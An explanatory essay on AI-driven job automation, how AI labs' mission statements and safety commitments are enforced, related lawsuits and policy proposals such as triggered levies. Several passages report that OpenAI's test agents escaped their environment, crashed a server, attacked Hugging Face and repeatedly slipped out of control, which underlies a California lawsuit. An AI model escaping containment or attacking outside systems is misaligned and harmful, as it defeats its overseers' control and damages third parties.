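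Evidence about what software can do can matter more. If she learned that software already did most accounting tasks reliably, and raised her 50% estimate to 90%, she would put the chance of automation in accounting at 54%, even with her original doubts about the lab. She should then train as an electrician. In reality, a lab's aim matters even less, because a rival could build the same software.

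Useful evidence about a task includes whether the result is easy to check, whether people already hand the task over to AI completely, and whether employers still hire beginners to do it. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT came out, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. The labs had the same ambitions for all of this work, so those ambitions alone don't explain the difference.

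### A mid-career worker

A mid-career employee has more to lose from changing occupation, but she can also wait. Suppose a 45-year-old bookkeeper earns $60,000. Retraining for an equally well-paid job would take two years and cost $150,000 in fees and lost pay. If she waits until she loses her job, retraining will cost the same, and she will lose perhaps another $30,000 from six months without work. Retraining now is cheaper only if the chance of losing her job to automation is above 83% (150/180). This assumes that she could still afford the course after losing her job and that other laid-off bookkeepers wouldn't have filled it.

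Older workers' jobs have held up better than beginners', but losing one may do more harm. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman Sachs found workers aged 35 and over were hurt most by AI layoffs and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. Five weeks' pay for the bookkeeper is about $5,800. Saving that much would be a sensible precaution, and she would still have the money if automation never came.

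Learning to use AI takes little time or money, but it may not raise a worker's pay. In Denmark, chatbot users earned no more on average than similar non-users. The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but this may be because people willing to try new tools are also better at finding good jobs.

### A union bargaining over AI

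A union can ask for terms that cost the employer money only if automation happens. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts with Las Vegas casino companies, for example, give workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 in severance pay for each year of service.

Suppose a union wants the same clause for 1,000 workers with an average of ten years' service. The employer would owe $20 million if it replaced them all. If the employer sees a 5% chance of doing so, it would expect the clause to cost $1 million, while a union that fears a 30% chance would value it at $6 million. If the union gave up $3 million in wage increases to get the clause, both would think they had gained. If the employer demanded $10 million in concessions, it might be planning more automation than it has admitted, though it might just be bargaining hard.

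Clauses like this depend on showing that technology caused a layoff, and an employer can usually point to something else, such as weak sales. They also do nothing when a company stops filling vacancies, which is how most of the decline in employment among young workers has happened, according to the employment data. Severance for any layoff, whatever the reason, would solve only the first problem.

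The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract with rules on how Hollywood studios use AI. Studios could not require writers to use AI, had to tell them when material they were given came from AI, and could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work when deciding credit and pay. These rules did not by themselves stop studios from hiring fewer people, but the contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. Such minimums protect beginners better than severance does, because a studio has to fill the positions even if it has a reason to leave them empty.

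## What courts, attorneys general and lawmakers do with mission statements

Hollywood writers can enforce rules on studios' use of AI because both sides signed a contract. The public has no contract with OpenAI or Anthropic, so a lab's mission statement binds it only where some other law makes the statement enforceable. That depends mostly on whether the statement is a charity's purpose, part of a company's charter or a paragraph on a website.

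### Charities, benefit corporations and web pages

A charity has to use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. It has no owners to challenge directors who spend the money on something else, so state attorneys general enforce this requirement. They can investigate, sue to recover assets and object to a sale. Donors usually can't sue unless they attached conditions to their gift.

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make a public benefit corporation's directors balance its stated purpose against profit. Those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI, which is private and worth roughly $800 billion, 2% is about $16 billion. At Anthropic, a group with about 24,000 shares would qualify at the offering price of $83, so listing on the stock market made the company's purpose much easier to enforce.

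Shareholders who sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for neglecting its mission would find it hard to win. Directors are protected if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision and chose something that a sensible person could approve. A board that read a report on call centres and concluded that automating them would benefit humanity would almost certainly meet that standard. The workers who lost those jobs couldn't sue, because the directors owe them no enforceable duty. Delaware has allowed PBCs since 2013, but its courts have decided so few of these cases that shareholders have almost no precedent to rely on.

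| Where the purpose appears | Who can enforce it | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| A charity's founding documents | Mainly state attorneys general | The charity used its assets for something else |
| A PBC's charter | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The directors failed to balance the purpose with other interests |
| A web page | Investors, customers or officials, under general laws against deception | The statement was specific, and false or misleading |

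Lawmakers can also make a company's published commitments enforceable. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI already had a voluntary framework, the Preparedness Framework, but in May it published a second document to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, compared the two. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger and to work with outside testers. The newer document omits the promise to stop, and OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

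So OpenAI promised less in the document that a regulator can enforce. A company that meant to keep every promise might do the same, since its lawyers would worry about fines for technical breaches. But outsiders should expect a lab's voluntary promises about sharing the gains from automation to shrink similarly if they ever become law.

### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In exchange, the attorneys general obtained 20 commitments. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit can order the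 company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release.

The company also agreed to publish the Charter and adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission. Taking the Charter off OpenAI's website would have broken the agreement, so its presence there is only weak evidence that OpenAI still believes every line. But the agreement makes the Charter's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI a stronger commitment than it was in 2018. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts this promise and explain how it would carry it out.

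In September 2026 the campaign assessed all 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, where it had no sign of a breach but little public information. It rated one partly met and three potentially breached, and considered it too early or too unclear to judge the other three. One potential breach concerns the rule about putting the mission first on safety. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping them "was not required".

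The committee has also used its power, according to its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who sits only on the non-profit's board. On September 9, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was joining its board. He would meet this requirement if he did not also join the company's board.

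Not For Private Gain presents a critic's case, and most of the doubts it raises come from missing information rather than proof of a breach. Its count still shows what attorneys general can enforce easily. They can check whether a company has appointed a director or published a report, but they would struggle to prove in court that AGI had failed to benefit "all of humanity", particularly if it made most people richer and some people unemployed.

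The special duty also covers only "safety and security", and OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how it interprets those words. They probably don't include unemployment, so OpenAI's directors could weigh shareholders' profits when deciding whether to sell software that replaces bookkeepers, as the directors of any other PBC can.

For people hoping to share in the gains, the Foundation's holding in OpenAI, worth close to $200 billion, is more tangible. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5% of the holding's value. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out about 5%, or $10 billion, a year. Not For Private Gain finds this slow for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI so soon. Altman has said he expects to have a system he would call AGI inside the company by the end of 2026. The Foundation is new and may spend more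 once it has staff, but its spending so far suggests less urgency than his forecast.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted up to $150 billion returned to the non-profit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

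Musk's lawsuit was the best chance so far for a court to rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. But after three weeks of evidence, the jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its answer on May 18, 2026 and dismissed the case.

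Musk had three years to bring his main claim. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits. According to The American Bazaar, to win on timing OpenAI had to show that the harm occurred before August 5, 2021 for the first count and before slightly later dates for the other two.

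OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the verdict substantive, saying it meant that Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo is right about that, so the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI has kept to its mission. The jury never reached another of OpenAI's defences, that Musk's gifts came without conditions and so created no charitable trust for him to enforce.

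Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested the appeal might be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as when a donor knew of a breach. Even if Musk had won completely, the case would not have decided whether OpenAI may automate most work, because he objected to who controls the technology and profits from it.

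California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is the official with the clearest authority over the charity, but he kept out of Musk's case. Musk had named him in the suit, and in early 2025 Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, as MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reports. He instead negotiated an agreement with OpenAI that gave the public much less than Musk was asking for but included commitments that he can enforce.

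### A company's warnings as evidence against it

California Attorney General Rob Bonta took OpenAI to court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. The case shows that what labs publish can also help show they knew of a danger, because a company can hardly deny knowing about a danger it has warned of.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He points out that OpenAI has been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested models in secure conditions with robust monitoring.

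The legal claims are unfair competition, which in California includes misleading the public, and public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. What the defendant knew matters in a nuisance claim. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld much of a nuisance ruling against former lead paint makers because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

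A general warning is fairly weak evidence of foresight, because a company can know that AI might one day carry out cyberattacks without knowing that a particular test will go wrong. What OpenAI's staff saw in the weeks before the attack is much stronger evidence. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Bonta says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If it missed them, Bonta has a better case for poor monitoring than for deliberate risk-taking.

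Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. It argues that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, but it also suggests the problem was well known.

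The penalty depends on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. If a court instead counted each person OpenAI had misled as a violation, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. Bonta also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI runs its tests, and these could matter more than either sum.

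Four campaign groups used the same approach more broadly that month when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 warning, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's S-1 statement that insurers might be unable to cover a disaster. The groups write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's assessment, so the two documents are not independent.

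Anthropic's insurance warning helps protect it from shareholder lawsuits, but it is now also evidence for people who want a court to restrain the company. A lab facing both kinds of lawsuit has to decide how much to warn. If courts gave general warnings much weight, labs might publish fewer of them, and the public would learn less about the danger.

This approach would do little for someone who loses a job to AI. Amodei has foreseen that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, but foreseeing a harm creates liability only if the law already forbids that harm. Companies are generally free to take business from one another by selling something cheaper, even if people lose their jobs. A bookkeeper could prove that Anthropic expected software to replace her and still have no case, so any protection would have to come from a new law.

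### Lawmakers who take the labs at their word

Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies are trying to get computers to do the kind of thinking people use to build rockets and discover new science. He said this would "make all cognitive labour economically redundant" and amount to "automating automation", as recorded on openparliament.ca.

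Bourgon argued that AI would differ from earlier machines such as tractors because, if it can learn any mental task, it can also learn the new office jobs that people move into. He said the companies expect to come close to this within a few years, but allowed that it might take ten if some advance is missing. He pointed to the surprising pace of recent progress, since AI that converses as well as today's had seemed 20 years away only five years before.

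His argument is strong on what would follow if the labs succeeded. It is weaker on whether they will, because one forecast that was too cautious doesn't show that the next one will be. The argument also leaves out manual work.

US Senator Bernie Sanders has made a similar argument about workers. In October 2025 his staff on the Senate's labour committee published a report that quotes technology executives on replacing people and estimates that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million US jobs, about three-fifths of the total, in ten years. His remedies include a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and a share of profits for workers.

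The estimate deserves little weight. Sanders's staff produced it by asking ChatGPT how susceptible each occupation was to automation, so it partly reflects what people have written about AI, including the labs' own claims. But the merits of his remedies, such as a shorter work week, don't depend on whether AI threatens 100 million jobs or 10 million.

Other lawmakers want to measure AI's effect on jobs first. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor every quarter, along with jobs they had created because of AI and vacancies they had decided not to fill. Counting those vacancies would capture the slowdown in hiring that layoff figures miss. But employers would still decide whether AI was the reason, and they have been reluctant to name it. New York added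 a box about automation to its mass-layoff forms in 2025, and in the first year employers almost never ticked it.

The AI laws already in force in California and Illinois would allow a company to replace its entire office staff with software. California's SB 53 deals with catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing, and it forbids uses that discriminate.

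### What the labs propose

The labs have suggested their own remedies. In 2025 Amodei suggested a levy of about 3% on AI companies' revenue, which governments would redistribute. Anthropic later published a longer list of options, including retraining grants, taxes on computing and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. It reserved the more drastic options for severe job losses. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed creating a public wealth fund and shifting taxes from wages towards capital. OpenAI has also suggested that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, according to Not For Private Gain. In June the OpenAI Foundation joined Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft as a founding partner of RAISE US, a non-profit that will help workers adapt to AI.

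These proposals sound more generous than they are. At current sales, a 3% levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $3.5 billion a year, or roughly $10 for each American. The revenue would grow with their sales, but not enough to replace lost wages. Suppose a lab's software replaces a bookkeeper who earned $60,000 a year, and her former employer pays the lab $6,000 a year for it. The levy would raise $180 a year from that sale, while the government would lose about $9,200 a year in Social Security and Medicare taxes on her salary, as well as income tax.

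The 5% stakes would be worth more, about $115 billion for the two companies, or a single payment of around $340 per American. But a government that owned the shares would lose money whenever it passed a rule that lowered their price. Not For Private Gain also objects that OpenAI hasn't said whether it would issue new shares or hand over the Foundation's. If the whole 5% came from the Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company, it would lose a fifth of its holding and OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

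The campaign makes a similar complaint about RAISE US, because OpenAI's contribution came from its charity, the Foundation, while the other companies seemed to be using their own money. It argues that the Foundation is not meant to be OpenAI's "PR or government affairs arm".

A proposal can serve a lab's interests and still be good policy. Retraining helps some workers even if it also improves OpenAI's reputation. But publishing a list of options doesn't commit a lab to any of them, and a lab can support a tax in principle while opposing every actual bill. Endorsing a specific bill with a rate and a starting date would be better evidence that the lab intends to share the gains.

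### Acting on intent or on effects

Regulators who wait for proof that labs can automate most work may act too late. Legislatures can take years to pass a law and set up an agency, and by then companies may have reorganised around AI and acquired the money to resist regulation. Labs also know about unreleased models that regulators haven't seen, so their plans are one of the few early warnings regulators have. On this view, a company's announcement that it will automate most work is enough reason for officials to prepare.

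The case for ignoring the announcements is that companies can change them whenever they like. If a law applied to any company that aims to automate most work, OpenAI could avoid it by deleting a sentence, and Mechanize would be penalized for being open about its aim. Labs would soon stop stating their aims in public, depriving outsiders of that information. Regulators could instead focus on measuring job losses, which hurt people in the same way whether or not anyone planned them.

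Which argument is better depends on what the regulator is considering. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion now on a system for retraining people quickly, and that this would save workers $20 billion if mass automation came. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of mass automation is above 5%. In the earlier example about sincerity, becoming much more confident that a lab meant what it said raised the lab's estimated chance of success from 18% to 28%. Both figures are well above 5%, so the government should spend the money without worrying about the lab's sincerity.

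If the same system cost $5 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 25%, and the decision would depend on whether the lab was sincere. At $8 billion the threshold would be 40%, and the system wouldn't be justified even if the lab was sincere. So a regulator needs to investigate a lab's motives only for measures of intermediate cost. Cheap preparation is sensible whether or not the lab is sincere, while very expensive measures need evidence about the technology or the job market.

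### Rules that wait for a measurement

Lawmakers can also pass a rule now that takes effect only when an agreed measure reaches a set level. The United States already does this to extend unemployment benefits, so lawmakers don't have to pass a new law during a recession. People in a state can claim for longer when the share of insured workers claiming benefits there averages at least 5% over 13 weeks and is at least 20% higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years.

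AI laws also use thresholds, but for computing. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. These numbers are easy to check, but they measure what goes into a model rather than its effect on workers, and a small, efficient model could replace more people than a huge one.

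For jobs, one possible indicator is the employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated from ADP's payroll records. A hypothetical law could work like this:

1. A statistical agency publishes the shortfall every quarter, using a list of occupations fixed in advance.
2. If it is 25% or more for two quarters running, a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue begins, and the money subsidises employers who hire and train beginners.
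3. The levy ends when the shortfall has stayed below 20% for two quarters. The gap between 25% and 20% stops the levy from switching on and off with every small change.

The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. In June 2026 there were 89 young workers in exposed jobs for every 110 there would have been if their numbers had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The levy would not have started yet, because the shortfall must first reach 25%. For that to happen, the 89 would have to fall to about 82 if the 110 stayed the same. At the recent pace, the shortfall would reach 25% around November 2027, and the levy would start once a second quarter confirmed it.

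An ordinary recession would not necessarily trigger this rule. If young people's employment fell by 10% in both exposed and less exposed jobs, the numbers would be 80 and 99, still a shortfall of 19%. A rule based on the national unemployment rate would be triggered by any recession and could miss a collapse in hiring among a group this small.

The choice of data would matter at least as much as the 25%. A law that used the Census Bureau's survey instead of ADP's records, or adjusted for education, might not take effect for many years. AI companies would have a reason to lobby for whichever method gave the lowest number, and lawmakers would have to choose one before knowing its results. The rule would also apply whether or not AI had caused the shortfall, so labs might have to pay for the after-effects of the pandemic.

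A threshold based on jobs will also be met too late if employers adopt AI slowly at first and then quickly. Lawmakers could add an earlier threshold based on what AI can do. For example, they could start building the subsidy system when an AI model completes half the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where the best score in July 2026 was 15.8%. Lawmakers would need an independent body to run the test, because a lab that had to pay if its models passed would prefer them to fail.

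OpenAI's April proposals included extra benefits that start automatically once measures of job loss pass a set level. A lab's support for a levy on itself, triggered the same way, would be better evidence of what it expects. A lab that expected AI to create enough new jobs to offset the losses would expect to pay the levy rarely, if ever, so it would have little reason to oppose it. It might still worry about paying for a slump it hadn't caused, but it could propose a better indicator.
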